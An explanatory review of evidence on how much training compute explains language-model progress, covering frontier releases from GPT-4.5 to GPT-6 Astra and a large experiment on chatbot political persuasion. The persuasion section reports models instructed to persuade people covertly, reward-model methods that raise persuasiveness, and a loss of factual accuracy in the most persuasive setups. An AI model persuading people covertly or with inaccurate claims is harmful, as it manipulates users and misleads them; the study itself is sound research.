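Mertens and colleagues attribute 77 percent of Llama 2's performance and 88 percent of GPT-4.5's to scale, but the exact percentages depend on which weaker model is used as the baseline. Their coefficients reproduce both figures with a baseline model trained on about 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is tiny by current standards. A baseline of 10²² FLOP gives 52 percent for Llama 2 and 81 percent for GPT-4.5. Comparing the two models with each other avoids this problem, but it requires knowing how much compute each of them used.

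### How much compute the top models used

OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute. Mertens and colleagues took their figure, about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that estimates the size of closed models, and they acknowledge that such estimates are very uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate is 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 60 times lower. But Epoch AI inferred it from benchmark scores, so using it to test whether compute predicts benchmark scores would be circular.

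GPT-4.5's training compute can also be estimated independently from its hardware. In a separate estimate of OpenAI's spending, Epoch AI put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running for 90 to 165 days. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision normally used for training. Even the largest cluster, running for the longest time at top speed, would have performed only about 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. At a more realistic 40 percent of top speed, the range is roughly 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With those figures and the same coefficient, compute accounts for between 1.7 and 2.3 of the 2.5 log-odds, or about 70 to 90 percent of the gain instead of more than 100 percent.

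Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 models whose compute figures came from LifeArchitect.ai. DeepSeek V3 then becomes the last top model, with 73.2 percent, and compute still makes the largest contribution, 1.5 log-odds. This check is weaker than it seems because the study's compute figure for DeepSeek V3, 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP, is what C = 6ND gives for all 671 billion parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens. The model is a mixture of experts, with only 37 billion parameters active. Using the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, only about four times as much as Llama 2 took. Compute would then contribute about 0.5 log-odds out of a rise of 1.8, and most of the gain would have come from something else.

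That correction is rough, because using active parameters for every mixture-of-experts model would also change the coefficient. But the overcount may explain why DeepSeek, known for training cheaply, ranks as the least efficient of the ten major developers. For the 61 larger models from major developers, the coefficient is only 0.47, so ten times the compute raises a score from 50 percent to 61 rather than 69. If the study overstates the compute of some of the largest models, the true coefficient for this group is probably higher.

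### What the regression leaves out

The study excludes ten reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, because nobody has published how much inference compute they used. Mertens and colleagues report that when these models are included, scale explains less of the progress at the frontier but remains the largest factor. The exclusion matters because every model to advance the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model, according to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which combined results from 38 benchmarks into one capability scale. On that scale, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09, below the 2.28 of OpenAI's earlier reasoning model o1. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training lets a developer reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training compute.

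The reliance on a single exam is a smaller concern. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis on MATH Level 5, compute was again the largest factor at the frontier, with a share of about 75 percent. The gap between efficient and inefficient models from one developer grew from 41-fold to 186-fold, perhaps because some developers trained specifically for mathematics.

A more basic limit is that nobody assigned compute to these models at random. The developer term removes any advantage that a company had throughout the period, but a company that improved its data while buying more chips would still make compute look more powerful than it is. Methods that work better at larger scale cause a similar problem, because their benefit looks like a benefit of compute. Gundlach and colleagues argue that, for this reason, estimates of progress over time may largely reflect growing budgets. Mertens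 and colleagues checked whether the effect of compute grew from period to period. Their estimate rose from 0.64 to 0.80, but the standard error of the change was larger than the change, so the data can't show whether the effect grew.

The regression also can't separate the effect of parameter count from the effect of data, because it includes only their product. The results therefore support a claim about compute, but not about parameter count.

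### How fast efficiency improves

Shared progress of 7.5 times over about 20 months works out at roughly 3.5 times a year. Other researchers have reached quite different rates.

Ho and colleagues built their capability scale from 1,324 scores of 179 models, without using any information on compute or dates. To isolate the effect of compute, they compared models within three Llama families, because models in a family share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. On average, ten times the compute added about 0.39 points, a bit over a third of the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Frontier models gained 0.30 points a year beyond what their compute predicted. Achieving the same gain through compute alone would have taken about six times as much, so the compute needed for a given capability fell to about a sixth of its previous level each year.

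The total gain at the frontier was 0.55 points a year, and by this estimate better methods and data accounted for slightly over half of it, far more than Mertens and colleagues found. Part of the disagreement arises because Mertens and colleagues used a high figure for GPT-4.5's compute and excluded reasoning models, both of which make scale look more important. But Ho and colleagues' result is fragile too. The Llama 3.1 family alone implies that efficiency improves 20-fold a year, the Llama 2 family implies 4-fold, and the full uncertainty range runs from 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues also assume that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large budgets.

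In 2026 Epoch AI's best guess was about 10 times a year once post-training is included, with an 80 percent chance that the true rate lies between 2 and 50. It also reported researcher Parker Whitfill's criticism that an earlier estimate had treated all companies as equally good at any given time, which might have made progress look up to nine times faster than it was. The regression of Mertens and colleagues doesn't make this assumption, because it gives each major developer its own term. At the low end, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts the gain from algorithms at about 1.6 times a year, with data and model size held fixed. That rate is narrower because it leaves out better data, so it doesn't contradict the higher ones.

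### Compute and the best attainable score

All these estimates concern how well models do on average for their compute. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, studied how well the best models do. They used about 5,000 existing evaluations and added some 2,400 open-weight models released up to March 2026. For six benchmarks, they estimated the score that only 2 percent of post-trained models exceed at each level of pre-training compute. This score serves as a ceiling on what good post-training can reach.

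Zhang and colleagues estimated the ceiling by fitting an S-shaped curve, with a penalty 49 times as large for a model above the curve as for one equally far below it. The curve therefore lies near the top of the data without following every outlier. They avoided using the highest score because a single unusual model can set it. One fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 48 percent on MATH Level 5, while the next best version of the same base model scored 8 percent. The gap may mean that the model had trained on the test questions. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the curve puts the ceiling at 56 percent on MMLU-Pro, 54 percent on MATH Level 5 and 83 percent on IFEval, a test of following instructions.

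This ceiling almost always rose with compute, whereas raw models, meaning those with pre-training only, often scored below others trained with less compute. Part of this contrast comes from the method, since a ceiling drawn from dozens of fine-tuned versions is bound to be smoother than individual scores. Raw models were already close to the ceiling on MMLU-Pro, which depends heavily on knowledge, but far below it in mathematics and on IFEval, where post-training had much more to add.

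Zhang and colleagues tested whether the ceilings last by fitting them to models from one period and checking them against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and a set of graduate-level science questions, the share of newer models below the ceiling stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98 percent. A ceiling set far too high would also pass that test, so they measured how closely the ceiling followed the best models, and this stayed stable on the same four benchmarks. The periods were short, though, with the last three covering only July 2024 to March 2025. The ceilings mostly held for the newly tested models released later, with mathematics again the main exception.

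The ceiling on mathematics scores kept rising, and among the newest models it rose mainly at high levels of training compute. The IFEval ceiling also rose at first, but less. Developers were evidently still finding better ways to train models for mathematics, so a ceiling estimated one year could be too low the next.

Zhang and colleagues also looked at parameter count, which Mertens and colleagues could not test in their regression. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the estimated ceiling in mathematics rose from 3 percent at the start of their data to 94 percent at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15 percent to only 52 percent, and larger models kept a clear lead. The ceiling for a given amount of compute could still have been stable, because developers now train small models on far more text, which takes more compute. The results also help explain why Hooker found small models beating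 many larger ones. Hooker used the older version of the leaderboard, where extra compute brought little or no gain in the later periods on any test except MMLU.

Both studies support treating compute as a rough limit on what a model can do, especially on tests of broad knowledge, and both found wide variation below that limit. Someone who knows only that a model's pre-training took 10²⁴ FLOP can be fairly confident that it won't score much above 56 percent on MMLU-Pro. But they can't tell whether it will score 50 percent or 20, because that depends on its data and post-training. For mathematics, they would also need to know when the model was made.

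## GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and Claude Mythos Preview: three tests of scale at the frontier

Between February 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced three models that seem to differ sharply in scale from their predecessors. GPT-4.5 took far more compute to train than GPT-4, GPT-5 probably took less than GPT-4.5, and Claude Mythos Preview was probably larger than any model Anthropic had sold before. Each release is a rough natural experiment that may show what happened when one company changed the scale of its models. A regression over hundreds of models, like the one that attributes 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute, can't show that.

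OpenAI and Anthropic have not published the most useful numbers about these models, their parameter counts and training compute. They disclose prices and test scores, and customers can measure how fast the models run. Outsiders estimate training compute from this information or from the number of chips a company has, and their estimates for GPT-4.5 differ more than tenfold. The parameter counts in circulation are guesses or rumours.

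### When frontier models shrank

Leading models grew enormously from GPT-1 to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Then the trend reversed. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated that the best models at the end of 2024 had roughly a tenth as many parameters as GPT-4.

The estimate for closed models is based on speed and price. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's active parameters from memory, so a smaller model runs faster and costs less to run. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for the original GPT-4 and $10 for GPT-4o, which also produced text two to three times as fast as GPT-4 Turbo. Erdil admits that the figure for GPT-4o could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Open-weight models are better evidence, because anyone can count their parameters. Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 2, which has 123 billion parameters,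 both beat the original GPT-4 on an average of many benchmarks, though they are smaller than GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters in 2020.

Distillation and training on more text per parameter account for part of this. Erdil adds that reasoning gives developers another reason to keep models small, because fast, cheap tokens become much more valuable when a model writes ten tokens of reasoning for every token the user sees. Training compute could still rise without a larger model, as it did when Meta trained Llama 3 70B on far more text than Llama 2 70B.

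Erdil didn't expect models to keep shrinking, and gave 80 percent odds that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4.

### GPT-4.5 and the pre-training trend

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 and called it "the next step in scaling the unsupervised learning paradigm", meaning pre-training. People were disappointed. According to *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, an essay on the model's reception, OpenAI's own launch video showed small gains over GPT-4o and worse results than o3-mini, a reasoning model about 50 times cheaper. Six weeks later OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4.5. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet.

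Most people were comparing GPT-4.5 with models only a few months older, which already benefited from two years of better methods. Judging pre-training alone requires an estimate of how much a tenfold increase in compute should have improved scores. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* bases its estimate on the eight text-only Llama 3 models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Meta released them within eight months in 2024, so its methods probably changed little, and the differences in their scores come mostly from compute. A line through those scores predicts the score for any larger amount of compute, and GPT-4.5 scored on or above that line. Starting instead from GPT-4's score and adding both the extra compute and two years of better methods, at a fourfold gain per year, gave much the same prediction.

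The result depends on how much compute GPT-4.5 used. The essay puts GPT-4 at 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, based partly on reports that OpenAI ran 25,000 A100 chips for about three months, and assumes ten times as much for GPT-4.5. The resulting estimate of 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is well inside the range consistent with OpenAI's likely hardware, 1.2 to 5.7 × 10²⁶. It also removes most of GPT-4.5's shortfall in the regression by Mertens and colleagues, who had assumed 16 times as much compute.

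There are still reasons to doubt the extrapolation. The largest Llama 3 model was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the line has to extend to nearly seven times the compute of its last point. OpenAI's post-training also differs from Meta's. One reader of the essay objected that post-training has become more effective with each generation, and perhaps more focused on popular benchmarks, so nobody can isolate the effect of pre-training without access to the raw models.

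Even so, GPT-4.5 is poor evidence that scaling had stopped working. More pre-training seems to have improved the model about as much as it used to, but by 2025 OpenAI could get the same improvement for much less money.

### GPT-5 and reasoning training

GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5's final training run very likely used less compute than GPT-4.5's. No earlier GPT model had used less training compute than its predecessor, and OpenAI had raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-number generation.

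The main cause was a new use of reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem many times, a checker finds the attempts that reached the right answer, and training makes the steps in those attempts more likely. After enough problems, the model learns to write out longer reasoning, check it, and start again when an approach fails. The method works best where answers are easy to check, as in mathematics and programming.

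Reasoning training was also cheap at first. Before about September 2024, developers typically used a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. In Epoch AI's illustrative figures, GPT-4.5 cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. Tripling the pre-training would have cost another $400 million, while tripling the post-training would have cost another $4 million and, with the new techniques, helped at least as much. This explains the tenfold saving in pre-training, since a developer could spend $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on reasoning training and match the $202 million model. Epoch AI warns that the factor of ten is rough, because it comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark.

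Applying the same training to GPT-4.5 might have produced something better still, but reinforcement learning requires running the model through enormous numbers of attempts, which takes longer and costs more when the model is large. Developers also need many experiments and a supply of good problems to get it right. OpenAI was short of time because Anthropic was ahead in coding and the public had expected a GPT-5 since late 2023. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

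Part of the improvement comes from computation done each time a user asks a question, because the model reasons before it replies. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, gives an example in which only this inference compute changed. Using 34 models, Amin fitted a line that predicts a model's score on GPQA Diamond, the science test, from its score on a coding test. At a higher reasoning setting, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 moved up by 7.8 points relative to this line, with the same parameters. That is about as far as the models typically lie from the line, which is about 8 points. This is a single comparison, and it measures the balance between two skills rather than overall ability. Still, it means that a benchmark score is hard to interpret without knowing how much reasoning the model used.

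GPT-5 is limited evidence that a small budget is enough, because the comparison covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, much of it for the experiments that made the cheaper run possible. OpenAI may also have used a larger model to write training data for GPT-5. If so, some of that model's compute arguably belongs in GPT-5's total.

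A very large training run didn't guarantee the lead either. xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, according to Transformer, but testers didn't find it clearly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which some observers blamed on weaker methods.

### Why Epoch expected larger runs to return

Developers could scale up post-training with little extra compute only because it was a tiny part of the total. Epoch AI cites an estimate that they could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1 percent of pre-training compute reaches 10 percent after four months and equals it after eight. Tripling post-training then takes as much extra compute as tripling pre-training. In September 2025, Epoch AI expected this rate of growth to last not much more than a year and predicted that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute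 than GPT-4.5.

A shortage of chips had also held OpenAI back. You estimates in the Transformer article that the company had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them, probably for months. OpenAI also needed those chips to serve customers and run experiments. New data centres would ease the shortage, though You expects no pre-training run of that size until 2027.

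There was also a commercial argument for bigger models. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* points out that long reasoning makes every answer expensive, so at some point it becomes cheaper to run a larger model that needs fewer tokens for the same answer. Reinforcement learning also has to cover each kind of task separately, and sometimes weakens other skills, whereas pre-training improves nearly everything at once.

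### The jump to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but limited access to selected partners, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) also describes a jump in general ability. The company measured this with its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which grew out of the multi-benchmark scale by Ho and colleagues. Anthropic's version includes hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores don't match Epoch's.

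Anthropic drew one line through the scores of its best models before a chosen date and another through those after it, then compared the slopes. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, progress sped up from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, released only two months before Mythos Preview, it sped up by a factor of 4.3. The higher figure is fragile because it depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview's score, which is uncertain because few of the benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model accurately.

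The system card for Opus 4.7, published nine days after the Mythos Preview announcement, places Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the old trend of 13.6 points a year, or about five months ahead of it. The gains on some individual tests look less dramatic. In one, the model has to make a language-model training program run faster. The average speed-up was 17 times for Opus 4.5, 34 times for Opus 4.6 and 52 times for Mythos Preview, so the latest step was proportionally smaller than the one before.

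The evidence that Mythos Preview was larger is indirect. Anthropic later sold models of the same class under the name Fable and placed them above Opus, its previous top tier, according to LeoDex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5*. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote in *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) that Mythos was substantially more expensive to run. Price is a weak sign of size, though, because a company can lower it through better software or a smaller profit margin. Anthropic made Fable 5.2 considerably cheaper than Fable 5.1 and up to 30 percent faster, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

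Greenblatt estimated training compute from Anthropic's supply of chips. Amazon's Rainier data centre had about 500,000 Trainium 2 chips in November 2025, which at top speed could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁷ operations a month. If Anthropic used a third of them for three months at 30 percent of top speed, the training run took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A commenter assumed about 300,000 chips, nearly twice as many as Greenblatt did, at 40 percent of top speed and got 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Both calculations indicate roughly how much compute Anthropic could have used, but not how much it did use.

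Even assuming that the model was larger, people disagree about how much that mattered. Greenblatt thought the gains came substantially from "scaling up and/or improving pretraining", a phrase that leaves open which of the two did more. Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to human research and won't publish the details. This attribution doesn't separate the effect of size from that of better methods, because Anthropic was checking whether earlier AI models had accelerated its research, and interviewed staff to rule this out. For that purpose, a decision by its researchers to train a much larger model would count as human research, just as a new algorithm would.

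Opus 4.7 is the nearest thing to a control. Anthropic built it at about the same time as Mythos Preview, kept it in the older product tier, and found it only about 1 point above the old trend, within the usual error. If general improvements in method had caused the whole jump, Opus 4.7 should probably have shared more of it. This is evidence for the role of size, or of something that works only at large size. However, Anthropic may have started training Opus 4.7 before the new methods were ready, or the methods may have been too expensive for a cheaper product. Anthropic could also have distilled Opus 4.7 from Mythos Preview, in which case the smaller model would have needed the larger one's help just to stay on the trend.

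Another possible test is which skills improved most. Greenblatt expected better pre-training to help most with skills that are hard to practise through reinforcement learning, whereas progress in 2025 had been concentrated in skills that are easy to practise that way. A developer with both models could check this on tasks whose answers are hard to grade. In the results LeoDex reports, Fable 5's lead over OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro varied a lot: it was 21 points on a set of software engineering tasks but only 2 on Epoch's index.

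### GPT-6 Astra and the return to scale

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch estimates that its training used about 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the most of any model in Epoch's database, as Our World in Data reported in December. That is between 1.6 and 8 times as much as GPT-4.5 plausibly used, so the forecast that GPT-6 would surpass it appears to have come true. You's forecast was a little too cautious, since the estimate is only 6 percent short of 10²⁷ and such estimates are never that precise. However, about half of the notable models in the database have no compute figure, including many of the newest, and none of the top seven by compute is Anthropic's.

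OpenAI's one relevant disclosure is that pre-training used more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas. *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (Lü Qian 吕倩, 2026) attributes this statement to Aidan Clark, OpenAI's vice-president of research. A hundred thousand H100s at 40 percent of top speed would need about nine months to perform the estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. If that estimate is right, OpenAI probably had faster chips or considerably more than 100,000 GPUs. The figure of 10 trillion parameters is only a rumour, which the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn repeated from social media in *OpenAI曝光GPT-6！传10万亿参数，8月强行发布*.

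The benefit of GPT-6 Astra's larger run depends on the test. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the model scored 166 on Epoch's index, against 162 for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol and 164 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1. It set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by 3 points in software engineering. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, found in *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that the model only tied with GPT-5.6 Sol on its general index, at 61.

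GPT-6 Astra did need fewer tokens, scoring 2 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on the same firm's coding index with a third of the tokens. The essay on GPT-4.5 had predicted that heavier pre-training would replace some of the reasoning in this way. But OpenAI charged 2.5 times as much per token, so the model wasn't yet cheaper in general. The higher price roughly cancelled out the lower token use on the coding index, and on the general index GPT-6 Astra cost more for the same score.

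All of this can't be credited to size, either. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, mentions "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". The newsletter Latent Space calls the model "lightly looped", which suggests that it sends text through some of its layers more than once. Looping increases the computation per token without adding parameters, so it would make it harder to tell whether an improvement came from a larger model or a better design.

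### A tie on the index, a gap at work

In November 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174 on Epoch's index, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it soon afterwards. Small differences on this index mean little. Fable 5.1 scored 164 in Lee's comparison but 166 in October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), a change as large as the gap that had separated it from GPT-6 Astra.

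Inference compute also complicates these rankings. Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis' general index, where GPT-6 Astra had scored 61. But O'Shei (2026) points out in *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* that Fable 5.2 generated 275 million tokens and took an average of 45 minutes per task. GPT-6 Astra used 42 million tokens, according to the firm's page *GPT-6 Astra (max)*. The two scores don't show how much of its 4-point lead Fable 5.2 would keep if both models used the same number of tokens.

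Epoch AI also tests models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standard it expects of employees. On these tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Fable 5.2, despite their tie on the index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested met the employee standard. A month earlier, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65 percent.

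The October round had only 11 tasks, so a gap of 17 points amounts to less than two tasks' worth of credit. Rankings also differ across other work tests. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as finance, law and chip design, but finds it weak at software engineering. Two models can evidently reach the same general score with quite different strengths, and even if the companies published their training compute, it wouldn't predict which tasks each model does well.

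If Epoch AI is right that GPT-5 used even slightly less training compute than GPT-4.5, the best model doesn't always come from the largest training run. GPT-4.5 is reasonable evidence that extra pre-training still improved models in 2025, because OpenAI presented it mainly as an increase in pre-training and its scores fit a trend drawn from other models. It isn't clear how much size contributed to Mythos Preview's jump. To find out, Anthropic would have to train an Opus-sized model with the same data and methods, give it the same amount of reasoning, and publish the results for both models.

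## What makes a chatbot persuasive: an experiment with 19 models

Companies' releases rarely separate the effect of size from that of post-training, but researchers who run the models themselves can vary the two independently. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) does this for persuasion, comparing how size, post-training and instructions affect how far a chatbot shifts political opinions. This ability bears directly on risk because a propagandist could use a persuasive chatbot as easily as a charity could.

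### How the experiments worked

The team ran three experiments between December 2024 and May 2025 with UK adults recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The experiments produced 76,977 responses from 42,357 people and covered 707 issues, with a balance of left-wing and right-wing positions. Each participant rated a policy, such as cutting the UK's carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. The rating was the average of three answers on a scale from 0 to 100. The participant then chatted with one of 19 models, for about nine minutes on average, and rated the policy again. The model had instructions to persuade the participant to take one side without revealing that aim.

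A control group chatted about something harmless, such as cats or dogs. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings after the conversation. If people who talked to a persuasive model average 60 and the control group averages 52, the effect is 8 percentage points. Many small shifts can produce this difference, so it doesn't mean that 8 percent of people switched sides.

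The models' training compute ranged from 7.2 × 10²¹ FLOP for Qwen1.5-0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, to an estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok-3, about 64,000 times as much. To isolate the effect of scale, the team gave ten raw open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. The other models, such as GPT-4o, kept their developers' own post-training.

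### What a larger model adds

Among the ten models with identical post-training, each tenfold increase in training compute added 1.83 points of persuasion, with a 95 percent interval of 1.42 to 2.25. The smallest model moved opinions by 1.2 points, while Llama 3.1 405B, with about 5,000 times as much compute, moved them by 8.7. No change of prompt or post-training in the study made a difference that large, so scale is a good explanation for the differences among all the models.

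It is less clear whether parameters or compute matters more for persuasion. Qwen1.5-32B and the 8-billion-parameter Llama took almost the same compute to train, but the Qwen model moved opinions by 7.4 points and the Llama by 5.2. Having more parameters may have helped, but the two models come from different companies, and Qwen's own 72-billion-parameter model did worse than its 32-billion one.

Among models with their developers' own post-training, the gain per tenfold increase in compute was only 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. This is weak evidence that scale stops helping at the frontier. There were few such models, outsiders had to estimate the compute of most of them, and differences in post-training could have hidden a real benefit. With all the models pooled, the gain was 1.59 points.

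Comparing versions of one model gives better evidence on post-training. The August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.6 points, and the March 2025 version moved them by 11.8. The later version also beat the much larger GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok-3 (9.1) in the same experiment. Hackenburg and colleagues put the gap between the two GPT-4o versions at 3.5 points, more than the 3.2 points their pooled trend predicts from a hundredfold increase in compute. They therefore conclude that future gains are more likely to come from post-training than from scale.

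The 3.5-point gap between the two versions of GPT-4o includes conversations in which the team had added its own persuasion method. Without those, the gap is 3.15 points. The trend among the ten uniformly trained models predicts a gain of 3.7 points from a hundredfold increase in compute, so OpenAI's changes made GPT-4o more persuasive by about as much as that increase would, not clearly more. This assumes that the two versions are the same size, which OpenAI hasn't confirmed.

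Qwen1.5-72B avoids that last problem because its parameter count is public. It moved opinions by 6.3 points with the team's basic post-training, and the chat version from its developer, Alibaba, moved them by 8.7. At 1.83 points per tenfold increase in compute, a model with the basic post-training would need about 20 times as much compute to match Alibaba's version.

Newer models also differ in how persuasive they are, though it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from scale. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven newer models in experiments with 19,145 people. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive overall, and xAI's Grok 4 was the least. In the first experiment, the chatbots raised the share of people who took the side they argued for on immigration by 20 percentage points, compared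 with 14 for a campaign video. The researchers attribute the chatbots' persuasiveness to recent gains in general capability, but they didn't vary capability separately from other factors.

### Training a model to persuade

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried two methods for making models more persuasive. One was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good examples. The team predicted each person's final opinion from their starting opinion, age, politics and similar facts, then picked out the conversations that had moved people furthest beyond the prediction. They used about 9,000 of these as training examples.

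For the other method, reward modelling, the researchers fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move by the end. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies, the reward model scored them, and the person saw only the highest-scoring one. This method leaves the chatbot's parameters unchanged, so it is as much a scaffold as a form of training.

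The table gives the persuasive effect in percentage points for models in the second experiment. The team could not apply the fine-tuning to OpenAI's models.

| Model | No persuasion training | Fine-tuning | Reward model | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.6 | 7.8 | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.5 | – | 8.4 | – |
| GPT-4.5 | 11.4 | – | 11.5 | – |

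Fine-tuning made no reliable difference, while the reward model added 2.3 points on average to the two Llamas. The study's headline figure, a gain of up to 51 percent from post-training, is the smaller Llama's rise from 5.93 to 8.97 points, or about 3 points on a 100-point scale. The reward model made the larger Llama 28 percent more persuasive, about the same as the 29 percent gain from moving from the small Llama to the large one, which used about 50 times the compute.

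With the reward model's help, the 8-billion-parameter Llama beat the plain 405-billion-parameter one. Its 0.4-point lead over GPT-4o was within the margin of error, and it remained well behind GPT-4.5. The reward model helped the commercial models much less, adding 0.6 points on average across two experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies to any one message are more alike, so the reward model has less to choose from.

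But the small model relied on a fine-tuned GPT-4o to judge every reply, and writing 12 replies with an 8-billion-parameter model takes as much computation as writing one with a 96-billion-parameter model. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with limited computing power could use such methods to build highly persuasive systems, a concern for anyone tracking disinformation. Their result supports the warning for people who can also use a large judge and collect tens of thousands of conversations with measured changes of opinion. They did not test whether a small judge would work as well.

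Researchers also haven't settled which kind of training works best. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) had 835 people read texts by versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama. Fine-tuning on persuasive arguments made the texts change attitudes more, but further training on pairs of stronger and weaker arguments added nothing. The study was much smaller than the 19-model experiment, and its participants read texts instead of holding a conversation.

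### Facts, and false ones

The instructions given to a model also affected how persuasive it was. The team gave the models one of eight prompts at random, most of them based on theories of persuasion. One told the model to tell stories, another to appeal to the person's moral values, and a third to draw out the person's views before arguing. The most effective prompt, which told the model to present facts and evidence, produced an effect of 10.60 points, against 8.34 for a basic prompt to be as persuasive as possible. That difference of 2.3 points is the 27 percent gain from prompting. For comparison, the pooled trend predicts a relative gain of about 15 percent from training a frontier model with ten times the compute. The storytelling prompt did no better than the basic one, and drawing out the person's views did worse. Tailoring the argument to the individual, often feared as the main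 danger, added 0.4 points.

Hackenburg and colleagues think the best prompt works because it fills the conversation with information. They used GPT-4o to count the checkable claims, and its counts agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers. Across the eight prompts, each extra claim per conversation was associated with 0.30 points more persuasion. They estimate that the number of claims accounts for 44 percent of the explainable variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions they tested, and 75 percent among the commercial models.

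The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. The reward model raised the Llamas' output by only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, that accounts for about 0.35 of the 2.3 points it added, so most of its effect must have come from choosing replies that were better in some other way. The prompt doesn't work on every model, either. When Chen and colleagues reused its exact wording, it made Claude and Grok more persuasive but OpenAI's models less so. GPT-4.1's effect on the share of people who took its side fell from 17 percentage points to 13.

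Packing in claims also reduced accuracy. An AI fact-checker with web access rated 81 percent of all claims as accurate, but the most persuasive setups were less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate under the information prompt, compared with 78 percent under the others. That version was also about 13 points less accurate overall than the older, less persuasive one. The reward model lowered the Llamas' accuracy too, but only by 2 points.

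Size didn't guarantee accuracy, just as it didn't guarantee persuasiveness. Larger models were more accurate when post-training was the same, but this pattern didn't hold among the commercial models. In one experiment, more than 30 percent of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for the small Llama and much higher than for GPT-3.5, which was over two years older.

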